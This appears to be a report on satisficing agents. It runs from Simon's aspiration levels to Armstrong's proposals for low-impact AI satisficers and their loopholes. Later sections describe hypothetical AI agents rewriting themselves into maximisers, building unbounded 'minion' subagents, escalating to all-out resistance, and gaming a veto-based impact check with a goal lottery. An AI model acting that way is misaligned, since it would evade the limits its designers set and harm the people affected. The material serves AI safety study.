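# How satisficing agents behave toward utility maximisers and minimisers

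## What satisficers, maximisers and thresholds are

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that meets a standard of "good enough" instead of looking for the best one. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they cannot survey every option or work out every consequence. Economists, psychologists, game theorists and some writers on artificial agents have used it since.

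A satisficer acting alone is fairly easy to picture. It looks for something good enough and stops when it finds it. Its behaviour is harder to predict when another agent is maximising or minimising a quantity that the satisficer also cares about, but only up to a point. The satisficer might help, stand by, fight back or let the other agent use it. Much depends on what exactly has to be good enough, which can be defined in at least half a dozen ways.

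### Utility, maximisers and minimisers

A utility function u gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes better. Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so the agent also needs a way to value a gamble. The usual way is to calculate its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

E(u) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

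The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles, each of which ends in a loss of €10 or a gain of €20. The probability of losing is one half in the first gamble and two thirds in the second. If utility equals money, the first has an expected utility of 5 and the second 0.

The standard justification for using this average rather than some other measure is a 1944 theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It puts three conditions on an agent's preferences. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to the agent as the middle one. Third, mixing the same third gamble into two others does not reverse their order. An agent that meets all three conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected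 value of some utility function. The theorem leaves the zero point and unit of that function open, as with temperature scales, so a threshold of "20" has no meaning until somebody has fixed the scale.

A u-maximiser, or M(u), always chooses the option with the highest E(u), and a u-minimiser, or M(-u), always chooses the option with the lowest. Because E(-u) = -E(u), minimising u is the same as maximising -u, so a minimiser can be just as clever and well informed as a maximiser. Any change in u is a gain for one and an equal loss for the other.

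### Simon's satisficer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that maximising requires an agent to attach a definite payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs, and know what each action will bring about, or at least with what probability. He saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed instead that the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology.

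Both $16,000 and $25,000 count as satisfactory here, yet any reasonable seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's first reply to this objection was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In that case, the seller takes the first offer that reaches the aspiration level. Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture likewise defines satisficing as forming an aspiration about how good an alternative to find, and ending the search once one meets it. The aspiration level rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

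A seller with a cut-off price may still be a maximiser. Suppose the seller must sell by tomorrow, and tomorrow's best offer will be $12,000 or $18,000 with equal chances. Waiting is worth $15,000 on average, so a maximiser takes anything above $15,000 today. In an appendix, Simon worked out the general rule that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day. To compute that price, the seller needs nearly complete information about the probability of future offers. Simon's satisficer instead starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers that come in.

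Simon's other example was chess. A player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, and does not ask whether a better one exists. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but when Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to look at fewer than 100 lines in each. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) tested a modern version of the idea on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players. Their satisficing model correctly predicted how complexity affected players' choices, and they rejected maximisation. This is good evidence about people in one demanding game, but it does not show that satisficing is a good policy everywhere. In their survey *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) report that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows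 the probabilities, but can do very well under deeper uncertainty.

Simon admitted that his rule guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one. A moving aspiration level solves both problems in the long run, since it falls until something qualifies and rises until little does. At any given moment, though, several options may qualify. Their order determines the choice if they arrive in sequence, but the definition leaves the choice open if they are all available at once. This gap is large for an agent among others. Helping a neighbour, ignoring it and getting in its way may all be good enough, and we cannot predict which the agent will do just from knowing that it is a satisficer.

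### Where the threshold sits

Here α is the aspiration level. Simon (1953) already gave three versions of the rule in a draft for the RAND Corporation, which has the same title as the later article.

The first version requires every possible outcome of an action, however unlikely, to have a utility of at least α. The second requires only that the action's expected utility meet the threshold, E(u) ≥ α, so a large enough prize can make up for a likely failure. The third allows some risk, as long as the chance of an outcome below α does not exceed a small number ε.

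The threshold can also be set relative to the best available option, so that an option is good enough if its expected utility is within ε of the best. With a fixed menu, this is the same as a fixed threshold at the best value minus ε. The two differ when the menu changes. If a much better option is added, an agent with a fixed α still accepts the same options as before, while an agent with a relative threshold may have to reject one it previously accepted. An agent with a relative threshold also has to know what the best option is worth, which Simon's decision maker does not.

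Two further definitions appear elsewhere in the literature. In the first, the agent accepts any of the top k options, however large the gaps between them, and its behaviour changes when an option drops to place k + 1. In the second, the agent has a floor and a ceiling for expected utility and acts when expected utility falls below the floor or rises above the ceiling.

### One choice, several verdicts

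These definitions are less alike than they sound. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) discussed artificial agents with a threshold on expected utility. In his example, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips meets its target once it is 90% sure it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A reader replied with a choice between a 90% chance of an enormous number of paperclips, with a 10% chance of none, and 20 paperclips for certain. This reader thought the satisficer would definitely take the certain 20. Another reader answered that the agent could just as easily take either option, because both meet the threshold. Each answer is correct for a different kind of agent. If the enormous prize is worth 1,000,000 and the threshold is 20, the gamble has an expected utility of 900,000, which is above the threshold.

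| Rule | The gamble | The sure 20 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | 900,000 | 20 | the gamble |
| Maximise the probability of reaching 20 | 0.9 | 1 | the sure 20 |
| Every outcome must reach 20 | fails | passes | the sure 20 |
| Chance of missing 20 at most ε | 10% | 0% | the sure 20 if ε is below 10%, otherwise either |
| Expected utility must reach 20 | passes | passes | either |
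| Expected utility within ε of the best | passes | fails unless ε is at least 899,980 | the gamble, for any modest ε |
| Among the top k options | first | second | the gamble if k = 1, either if k = 2 |
| Expected utility between 15 and 25 | too high | passes | the sure 20 |

The agent that stays close to the best option makes the same choice as the maximiser here, unlike most of the agents one would think of as modest. Where the prediction is "either", it doesn't determine which option the agent will choose. A satisficer with a low threshold faces such ties all the time, so it needs a tie-breaker. A maximiser needs one too, but as one participant in the same discussion observed, it will rarely face options that are exactly balanced.

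An agent with a threshold on expected utility can also be satisfied by a gamble that will almost certainly leave it with nothing. For example, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, which is enough for an agent with a target of nine.

### The satisficer that is a maximiser

The agent in the second row of the table, which maximises its chance of reaching 20, looks like a satisficer because it has no use for a twenty-first unit. It is nevertheless a maximiser in the full sense. Define a new utility function V that equals 1 when u is at least 20 and 0 otherwise, which is Simon's two-valued payoff again. Then

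E(V) = 1 × P(u ≥ 20) + 0 × P(u < 20) = P(u ≥ 20).

Maximising the expected value of V is the same as maximising the probability of reaching 20. The agent gains nothing from exceeding 20, but it always prefers a higher probability of getting there, even 99.9% over 99%. If effort doesn't reduce V, the agent has no reason to stop before certainty. Simon's house seller, by contrast, stops when the offer is good enough. Armstrong had this difference in mind when he wrote that an agent with bounded utility might "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has.

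Utility can also be bounded by capping it, so that the agent maximises E(min(u, 20)). The gamble is then worth 18 and the sure payoff 20, so the capped agent chooses the sure payoff, as the two-valued agent does. The two agents can differ when a payoff falls below the threshold. Offered a certain 19 or an even chance of 20 or 0, the capped agent takes the 19 (19 against 10), while the two-valued agent takes the gamble (0.5 against 0) because it values 19 no more than 0. The order of capping and averaging also matters. An agent that averages first and then caps, using min(E(u), 20), values both of the original options at 20, so it may again choose either.

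The term "satisficing" is used for both bounded utility and bounded rationality, which are easy to confuse. An agent has bounded utility if, beyond some point, it places no value on getting more. It has bounded rationality if it is limited in what it can know and compute. In the Nobel lecture, Simon described rationality as bounded when it falls short of omniscience. Either can occur without the other. A trader who wants unlimited money but can examine only a few deals has bounded rationality and unbounded utility, while an all-knowing agent with the function V has unbounded rationality and bounded utility. Simon's *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the given goals under the given conditions. By that standard the all-knowing agent is perfectly rational, though its goal is unusual.

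The distinction matters to anyone dealing with a satisficer. If the agent settles for 20 because searching is hard, good experiences may raise its aspirations, and an offer that satisfied it last year may no longer be enough. If it settles for 20 because it gains nothing from getting more, better offers will not raise its threshold.

### Other players

When an agent's payoff depends on what others do, a best response is an action that gives it the highest payoff given their actions. A maximiser that knows or correctly guesses the others' actions plays a best response. A satisficer plays an action whose payoff meets its threshold, and that action may or may not be a best response.

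The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple example of the difference. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 5 (for defecting on a cooperator), R = 4 (for mutual cooperation), P = 2 (for mutual defection) and S = 0 (for cooperating with a defector). Defection yields 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. It is therefore the best response to either action, so two maximisers get 2 each when they could have had 4.

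If the other player cooperates, both actions are good enough for a satisficer with an aspiration level of 4, who may therefore cooperate where a maximiser would not. If the other player defects, neither action is good enough, and Simon's rule selects neither until the aspiration level falls. With an aspiration level of 2, only defection is good enough against a defector.

Each player in this game has its own payoff, and a selfish player maximises that payoff and is indifferent to the other's. M(u) and M(-u), by contrast, push the same quantity in opposite directions. From a single round, though, an observer could not tell a selfish player from a player trying to minimise the other's payoff, because both defect.

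An agent aids a u-maximiser, M(u), when it spends effort on raising u, and resists a u-minimiser when it spends effort on stopping u from falling. Likewise, it aids the minimiser by pushing u down and resists the maximiser by keeping u from rising. An agent that raises u purely for its own purposes still aids M(u), and one that does nothing neither aids nor resists. An agent exploits another when it gains at the other's expense because of how the other chooses. For example, a defector exploits a partner that keeps cooperating when the defector collects 5 and the partner gets 0. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0 is the easiest to exploit, because it accepts even the worst payoff in the game.

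## A satisficer between a maximiser and a minimiser of the same utility

A satisficer S(u) that wants enough u but no more has a stake in any conflict between a u-maximiser, M(u), and a u-minimiser, M(-u). Stuart Armstrong wrote two short posts about this in March 2015, as part of his work on controlling powerful AI. He wanted an S(u) that would stay out of the conflict, and wrote that satisficers of this kind make "poor allies and weak enemies". The posts are sketches, and MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, described the 16 ideas he was publishing at the time as "of varying usefulness and polish".

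### The agent Armstrong wanted

*Defining a limited satisficer* starts from the intuitive picture of a satisficer as an agent that reaches its goal with the least effort and disturbs the world no more than necessary. If it can't reach the goal without making a mess, it accepts failure. Armstrong had argued a few days earlier that the usual definition guarantees none of this, because it leaves a satisficer's behaviour largely undefined, so he listed the features he wanted.

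Three of them describe S(u) itself. It would not effectively aid M(u), effectively resist M(-u), or have large impacts for small gains in u. The word "effectively" allows minor help. A satisficer that makes its nine paperclips has already helped a paperclip maximiser slightly, and Armstrong did not mean to forbid that.

The other conditions concern agents with unrelated goals. Let v be some other utility function, such as the number of staples in the world. For many possible v, though not necessarily all, Armstrong wanted a v-maximiser M(v) to find that:

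- it would gain little by turning S(u) into S(v);
- it would gain little from a deal in which it and S(u) each took on some of the other's goal;
- knowing whether S(u) exists tells it little about the future;
- it can expect about as much v with S(u) in the world as without.

These conditions measure the power of S(u) by how much it matters to everyone else. A staple-maker would gain a lot from converting an agent that is taking over factories to staple-making, or from bargaining with it, and would change its forecasts a great deal on learning that the agent exists. An agent that makes a few paperclips and stops would hardly matter. The conditions also give S(u) a reason to stay out of the fight over u, since an all-out struggle would use up resources that staple-makers and everyone else could have used.

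A commenter called Vaniver pointed out that this list contains no threshold. In a note added to the post, Armstrong explained that he was using "satisficer" informally, for an agent that tries to achieve a goal without making huge changes to the universe. Readers who prefer the standard notation could think of a threshold t that depends on facts about the world, such as how easy it is to increase u. People who design satisficers usually pick t after looking at what is achievable and how hard it is, and Armstrong wanted to automate that step too.

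### Resistance starts at the threshold

With a fixed threshold, the satisficer does not stay neutral. Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* objected that S(u) will do little while it has enough, but will use all its resources to fight a minimiser that threatens to push u below the threshold. A third, Luke_A_Somers, similarly said that S(u) would probably aid M(u) up to some level of u, and would certainly resist M(-u) after some level.

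An example invented for this report shows where these levels lie. The satisficer's threshold is 60, and u starts at 80. M(-u) lowers u once, and the satisficer can then restore up to 25 of the lost points. The satisficer slightly prefers less effort, so it does nothing when its threshold is met and otherwise restores no more than it needs to.

| Cut by M(-u) | u after the cut | Response of the satisficer | Final u |
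|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | none | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | none | 60 |
| 30 | 50 | restores 10 | 60 |
| 45 | 35 | restores 25 | 60 |
| 50 | 30 | cannot reach 60 | 30 to 55 |

The satisficer does not resist a cut of up to 20. If the cut is between 20 and 45, the satisficer undoes the part beyond 20, and it sides with M(u) while u is under 60. If the cut is more than 45, no available action is good enough, so the threshold rule does not determine what the satisficer will do.

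Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of satisficing. Absolute-level satisficing sets a fixed standard and demands nothing more once the situation meets it. If the standard is out of reach, the agent must do everything it can, as a maximiser would. Comparative satisficing demands a reasonable share of the largest improvement available. Hurka is discussing what people ought to do, but a designer could build either rule into an agent. Suppose a cut of 50 leaves u at 30, and the agent can restore at most 25 points. An absolute-level satisficer restores all 25, and u ends at 55. A comparative satisficer with a share of 40% restores 10, and u ends at 40. Simon's satisficer might do neither, because its aspiration level falls when good options are scarce. If the level fell to 30, the agent would leave the damage unrepaired.

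The comparative satisficer also helps M(u) and hinders M(-u) to some extent at every level of u. For example, with u at 80 and 25 more points available, it still adds 10. Only a satisficer with a fixed threshold has a range of u in which it neither helps nor hinders either agent.

Even within that range, the satisficer is neutral only because it prefers to avoid effort. Every value of u from 60 upwards is good enough, so the rule would equally allow the satisficer to lower u from 80 to 60 itself, helping M(-u) and getting nothing in return. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, makes a similar objection to the moral theory that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Every version he formulates permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

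### What a well-informed opponent would do

A minimiser that knows all this, and must use some resources for each point it cuts, will cut either 20 points or well over 45, because the satisficer would undo any damage beyond 20 if the total were 45 or less. The larger cut is more worthwhile if the satisficer gives up when it cannot reach its threshold. Cutting 50 points instead of 20 then lowers the final value of u from 60 to 30. If the satisficer instead keeps raising u as much as it can, the larger cut lowers the final value only from 60 to 55.

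The minimiser might do better still by working in stages. It could cut u to 60, disable whatever the satisficer uses for repairs, and then cut the rest. A satisficer that looks only at the present value of u would allow the sabotage, because u would still be 60. A satisficer with a threshold on expected future u would resist the sabotage as soon as it foresaw the final cut.

M(u) can exploit the threshold too. Suppose u is at 50, M(u) can add 15, and the satisficer can add up to 25. If M(u) acts first, u reaches 65 and the satisficer has no reason to act. If M(u) waits, the satisficer raises u to 60 and M(u) then raises it to 75, ten points higher than if it had acted first. If the satisficer used everything it had whenever u fell below 60, M(u) would even have a reason to lower u. Lowering it from 60 to 59 would make the satisficer add 25 points, leaving u at 84.

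To keep the satisficer's methods modest, Vaniver suggested that it consider actions roughly in increasing order of effort and harmful side effects, and take the first one that meets the threshold. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would try the curtains early. Launching a satellite to block the sun would come far down the list, and destroying the sun so far down that the agent would almost certainly never reach it. This works well when nothing opposes the agent. But a minimiser that jams the curtains and breaks the lamps pushes the satisficer down the list towards the satellite, so the escalation that the other commenter feared is still possible.

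### A threshold that moves

Armstrong answered the objection by saying that an all-out defence is "the kind of behaviour we want to avoid", and that he was following the intuition about satisficers more than the formal definition. He thought the threshold should come down when u becomes hard to raise. The commenter had already asked whether he meant an agent that stops when further improvement gets difficult, whether or not the result is good enough.

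Armstrong gave no formula for such a threshold, so this example uses a simple invented one. The satisficer aims for 60 but will use at most 10 units of effort, and it accepts whatever level that effort reaches. Suppose M(-u) has cut u to 50. If restoring each point takes 1 unit of effort, the satisficer gets back to 60. If M(-u) doubles the effort needed per point, the satisficer stops at 55, and if M(-u) raises it tenfold, the satisficer stops at 51. With a fixed threshold of 60, the satisficer would have used 20 units of effort after the doubling and 100 after the tenfold increase.

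A moving threshold therefore gives the minimiser a reason to make u harder to raise. This is a second way to keep u low, and it may take fewer resources than lowering u directly. M(u) has the opposite incentive, because a satisficer with more efficient tools will raise u further.

Whether this is a flaw depends on u. Armstrong had in mind goals like making paperclips, and he worried more about an agent that wrecks things to protect its paperclips than about one that loses them. But if u were a hospital's power supply, an agent that gives way whenever someone makes its job difficult would protect it badly. Fixing the threshold before the minimiser appears would remove the incentive to obstruct, but the satisficer would return to all-out defence. A designer could try to make the threshold respond only to natural difficulties and not to hostile ones. The satisficer would then have to tell them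 apart, and M(-u) would have an incentive to disguise its interference.

### The designer and the veto

In the second post, *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) proposes a way to get this behaviour without writing down a threshold. Two maximisers with nearly opposite goals jointly produce the satisficer. The procedure has four steps.

1. The programmers choose a utility function u with a ceiling that is easy to approach. In the comments Armstrong gave the example of a u that is 1 if the agent makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, for an agent that can easily make ten.
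2. An agent M(u-v), which maximises u minus v, designs a satisficer S(). It can affect the world in no other way. It does not know what u and v are, only that the ceiling of u is easy to approach.
3. A different agent, M(εu+v), examines the design together with the designer's whole history of reasoning, and accepts or vetoes it. Here ε is a small positive number, so this agent cares mostly about v, and it does know what v is. It makes its decision on the assumption that someone will later release it into the world to pursue its goal. The release is hypothetical.
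4. If the design survives, the programmers give it u, and it becomes S(u).

Both agents like u, but they want opposite things from v. A commenter on *Creating a satisficer* put this into two inequalities. Write Δu and Δv for the changes that S(u) makes to expected u and expected v. The designer gains if Δu - Δv > 0, and the vetoing agent gains if εΔu + Δv > 0. Together these give

-εΔu < Δv < Δu.

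Armstrong added that the changes are measured against what would happen if M(εu+v) were at large and S(u) did not exist. This makes M(εu+v) very protective of resources, because it expects to need nearly all of them for v. It regards anything ambitious that S(u) does as interference, unless it could later take over the project and use it for v. The designer objects to projects of that kind.

With ε at 0.01 and some more invented numbers, the reasoning looks like this.

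| Design | Δu | Δv | Gain to M(u-v) | Gain to M(εu+v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small paperclip machine | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Huge factory that uses up resources | 0.999 | -5 | 6.0 | -5.0 |
| Huge factory that M(εu+v) could take over | 0.999 | +5 | -4.0 | 5.0 |

Only the small machine suits both. The designer does not know v, so it may be unable to tell whether a huge factory would be good or bad for v, but it has no reason to propose one in either case. M(εu+v) would veto a bad factory, so the designer would get nothing, and would accept a good one, so the designer would lose 4.

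The ceiling on u is essential. At ε = 0.01, the vetoing agent would accept a loss of up to 10,000 in v for a design that raised u by a million. Armstrong said that with an unbounded u, the designer might be tempted to build something like a plain u-maximiser and count on M(εu+v) to let it through. A ceiling alone would not be enough, because a maximiser of a bounded u still seeks ever more certainty, which the veto is meant to stop.

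The resulting S(u) would be a poor ally to M(u). Once u is close to its ceiling, an M(u) that wants to raise the probability of a paperclip from 99% to 99.9999% can expect almost no help, because the vetoing agent would accept almost no loss in v for such a small gain. S(u) would also be a weak enemy to M(-u). Raising u all the way from 0 to 1 is allowed to reduce v by at most 0.01, so if M(-u) makes the required loss larger than that, the agent would veto a design that kept fighting. In effect, the threshold moves, and ε sets how much effort is too much. Armstrong did not work through an attack by M(-u), and his assumption that the ceiling is easy to approach would fail during one.

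The procedure would also fail if v were -u. The vetoing agent would then be maximising εu - u, which for a small ε means minimising u, and it would veto any design that raised u. The list of possible goals therefore has to exclude -u, which is M(-u)'s goal.

### Relying on ignorance

Armstrong kept the designer ignorant of v so that it couldn't plan to disrupt the world and then restore v. If the designer knew that v was the happiness of a man called Bob, it could build an S(u) that rampages through the world and then fine-tunes everything so that Bob is, on average, exactly as happy as before. A designer that doesn't know v does best to build an S(u) that does little.

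The commenter who wrote down the inequalities objected that if v measures harm to other people, the designer wants less of it, but the vetoing agent blocks any design that prevents too much harm. A mail robot built this way might skip a letter to stop one blind pedestrian from walking in front of a truck, but refuse to skip one to save two. Armstrong answered that v isn't known to measure harm or anything else that matters morally. He said that a v picked from a large class is probably nasty, as is -v, and he wanted neither strongly maximised. The commenter advised anyone who wants the agent to save people to put that into u.

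The commenter also called the scheme an attempt "to extract useful work out of ignorance". If v and -v are equally likely, as Armstrong preferred, their effects cancel in the designer's calculation, so Bob's happiness doesn't affect the result. Armstrong accepted the description but defended the method, arguing that ignorance can produce definite behaviour because an agent that doesn't yet know its own goal will gather resources and keep its options open. He added that the effects cancel only for the designer, since the agent with the veto knows what v is. The commenter found the idea clearer after this reply, but it doesn't settle which goals belong on the list of possible v, and the protection that S(u) offers depends heavily on that list.

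### Jessica Taylor's lottery

Jessica Taylor (jessicata) pressed the point about the list in the comments on Armstrong's post. She argued that if no v on it comes close to human values, S(u) might destroy what humans care about without changing the expected value of any v. Armstrong replied that destroying human values on a large scale means destroying or neutralising humans, which is hard to do without making the task of some M(v) easier or harder. Taylor then imagined an S(u) that lobotomises everyone, which would not change the expected value of any v if the goals on the list have no way of describing minds. Armstrong answered that it would do so indirectly, because an M(v) released into a world of lobotomised people would meet far less opposition and get far more v. Taylor said that this made sense, and that she had not realised the vetoing agent expected to be active in the world later.

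She had also suggested a simpler scheme in which the designer knows u, and M(εu+v) and M(εu-v) both hold a veto. The two vetoes would keep Δv between -εΔu and εΔu, with both changes measured from a common starting point. Armstrong thought this resembled giving the veto to a resource-gathering agent, an idea he describes in *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*. Such an agent has equal chances of later acquiring a goal or its opposite. It wants money and power now so that it can pursue whichever goal it gets, but it doesn't care whether anyone makes or destroys paperclips in the meantime. Taylor replied that the two arrangements differ, because M(εu-v) would veto an action that raises v by one and has no other effect on v, whereas the resource gatherer would not mind.

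Her last argument is the most serious. Suppose the designer can work out the expected value of each v by default, for instance because it has probabilities for the goals of whatever agent eventually controls the world. The designer could then create an S(u) that holds a lottery. The lottery selects some v, then selects either v or -v as the goal of a successor that also cares a little about u and takes control of the world. By adjusting the odds, the designer keeps the expected value of almost every v at its default.

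For a single v, suitable odds are easy to find. Suppose the default expectation of v is 20, a successor aiming at v would bring it to 100, and one aiming at -v would bring it to -100. A 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second give 0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 100 = 20. Expected v is unchanged, but the world is certain to end up at one extreme or the other, almost surely under an agent indifferent to human values. Since each successor also promotes u, the lottery may even be better than the small paperclip machine from the designer's point of view. Taylor sketched this argument but did not prove that suitable odds exist for a long list of goals at once. Taking a soft minimum over the different v instead of an average, as Armstrong had suggested for other reasons, would not help, because the lottery leaves each expectation unchanged.

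Armstrong's answers in the exchange all came before this argument, but his account of the default suggests a reply. The vetoing agent compares the lottery with a future in which it has itself been released and is pursuing v, not with one in which anyone might take control. If it expects to bring v to 95 itself, a lottery that yields 20 is far worse, and it will use its veto. To match 95, the lottery would have to favour v with a probability of 97.5%, which it cannot do for many competing goals at once. On this reading the lottery fails, but the defence depends entirely on a release that nobody intends to carry out. An S(u) that behaved modestly if someone released M(εu+v), and badly if no one did, would pass the same test, and the designer has no reason either to build one deliberately or to avoid doing so.

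Simpler schemes without the hypothetical release are fully exposed. One commenter on *Creating a satisficer* proposed dropping both maximisers and choosing whatever policy maximises

E(u) - (E(v) - v₀)²,

where v₀ is the value of v to expect if the agent does nothing. With v₀ = 20, the lottery incurs a penalty of zero. Squaring before averaging would catch it, since E((v - v₀)²) comes to 0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 120² = 9,600. But that formula also penalises the agent for ordinary uncertainty about v that it did nothing to cause.

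Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, offer a more developed formula of this kind. Their agent maximises u - μR, where u again has a ceiling that is easy to approach, R is a penalty for impact with no upper limit, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching the agent on makes to the expected value of any utility function in a large set, given any selection from a large set of facts about the world. This formalises two of the conditions from Armstrong's first post, that the agent's existence should be uninformative and that it should leave other goals about as well satisfied as before. Naiff and Goel (2023), reviewing proposals of this kind in *Low-impact agency*, still found low impact "elusive" to formalise.

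Conditioning on facts would detect some of Taylor's lotteries. If the draw depends on something that happens whether or not the agent is on, such as noise from a distant star, then conditioning on that noise settles the successor's goal. Expected v is then 100 or -100 instead of 20, and the penalty is at least 120. If the draw happens inside the agent, there is no matching fact in the world where the agent stays off, and the averages can still be equal.

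## When a satisficer can become or build a maximiser

A satisficer's modest aims may not limit its effects if it can rewrite its own program or build other agents, because it may become a maximiser or build one. Armstrong argued in 2011 that a self-improving satisficer can do this very easily, so people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers.

### The argument step by step

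The satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is content once E(u) reaches a threshold t. The argument has four steps.

1. The satisficer can rewrite itself, and finds this easy.
2. A u-maximiser produces at least as much expected u as an equally able satisficer, because it always takes the decision with the highest E(u) and the satisficer sometimes takes another.
3. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches t, it can also reach t by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self.
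4. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach t.

A reader objected to step 2, arguing that a satisficer might prefer safer strategies, while a maximiser buys any lottery ticket with a positive expected value. Armstrong replied that the satisficer can be more risk averse, but that its risk aversion is why it is worse at raising expected utility. The reply works for a threshold on E(u), because such a threshold does not account for risk.

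Armstrong allowed one exception to step 2, for cases where other agents penalise maximisers as such, and it matters a lot when there are several agents. Suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can read an agent's program and cooperates only with agents it expects to cooperate. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 4 that reliably cooperates gets 4. If it rewrites itself as a maximiser that takes the other's move as given, the other player foresees defection and defects too, so the payoff drops to 2, below the satisficer's aspiration level. If the other player can't see the rewrite, it goes on cooperating and the new maximiser gets 5. Another reader made a similar point about world domination. Attempting it would arouse opposition and might end in defeat, so an agent that needs only a little may do better with modest requests.

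Step 4 also has a gap because the threshold rule doesn't include effort, so the agent needs some further reason to prefer an easier route to a harder one. One reader noted that Armstrong's conclusion does follow for a satisficer of Simon's kind if it looks at easy options first and rewriting itself is one of the easiest.

### Allowed, along with much else

By March 2015 Armstrong had changed his emphasis, writing that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. In his example, the utility u rises with the square of the number of paperclips, the threshold is 0.5, and in one minute the agent will be able to press a button that makes one paperclip.

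Pressing the button brings u to 1, which meets the threshold whatever the agent does beforehand. The agent could become a u-maximiser, or a device that only presses this button. It could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could also become M(v) for many unrelated goals v. Pressing the button will have some small effect on almost any v. If the effect is good for v, M(v) will press it, and if the effect is bad, M(-v) will, so at least one of each pair is an acceptable successor. M(-u) is not acceptable, because it would not press the button.

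Under this version, the rule allows the satisficer to become a maximiser but gives it no particular reason to. A designer who wants the satisficer to have a small impact has to add that as a separate requirement.

In 2011 a reader asked why a satisficer whose prospects were already good enough would change. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the agent, whereas staying as it was might not, because a satisficer content to stay the same forever would never get anything done. The button example shows that this reply is overstated. When the minute is up, pressing gives 1 and not pressing gives 0, so only pressing reaches the threshold. An agent that foresees this can remain a satisficer and still expect a satisfactory result.

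### A threshold that requires the rewrite

In some cases, though, remaining a satisficer isn't good enough. The commenter BruceyB imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, on a game show that tosses a coin. If Sally loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the show offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses them.

Sally knows that if she wins, she will accept the 9, so her expected result as a satisficer is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one before the coin toss.

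BruceyB considered only the target of 9. Other targets give other answers.

| Sally's target | If she wins as a satisficer | Expected, as a satisficer | Expected, as a maximiser | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or less | may take the 9 | at least 8.5 | 9 | allowed |
| Above 8.5, up to 9 | may take the 9 | 8.5 if she does | 9 | needed |
| Above 9, up to 10 | holds out for the 10 | 9 | 9 | makes no difference |

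Sally needs the rewrite only if her target falls in a narrow range, low enough that she would settle too early but high enough that settling early would spoil her prospects. With a higher target, she already acts like a maximiser on stage.

Even in that range, she doesn't need to become a maximiser in general. A rule to refuse the first prize on this one show would be enough. Armstrong accepted the example and concluded more broadly that a satisficer which chooses a whole strategy in advance would in many situations behave like a maximiser anyway. One reader thought such an agent would stay closer to the original satisficer, because it can still break ties in its usual way when several strategies reach the threshold. That seems right, since with a target of 8.5, a Sally who plans ahead can still plan to take the 9.

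### Other kinds of threshold

The argument is weaker against satisficers that account for risk. In the earlier choice between a sure 20 and a gamble on 1,000,000, becoming M(u) amounts to taking the gamble, so any satisficer whose rule excludes the gamble must refuse to become M(u). A satisficer with a threshold on E(u) may accept the change, and one that must stay close to the best option has little to gain from it.

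An agent that maximises the probability of reaching 20 also rejects the rewrite, since becoming M(u) would lower that probability from 1 to 0.9. This should give the agents around it little reassurance, because it already maximises V and will build a helper that also maximises V if that makes success more likely.

One participant in the 2011 discussion tried to design a satisficer that had to keep its expected utility above the threshold in future, so that it couldn't reach the threshold once and then stop trying, but couldn't get the design to work. Once the agent reached its threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off. It would then receive no new information, so its expected utility would never fall, and a u-minimiser could destroy the paperclips without resistance.

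### A helper that carries on

A satisficer that is forbidden to modify itself can still build a separate maximiser. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considered this the more realistic danger. He argued that a simple and effective way to get enough of something is often to build a "minion" that gathers resources without limit. The satisficer soon has enough, but the minion keeps working unless somebody has taken care to stop it.

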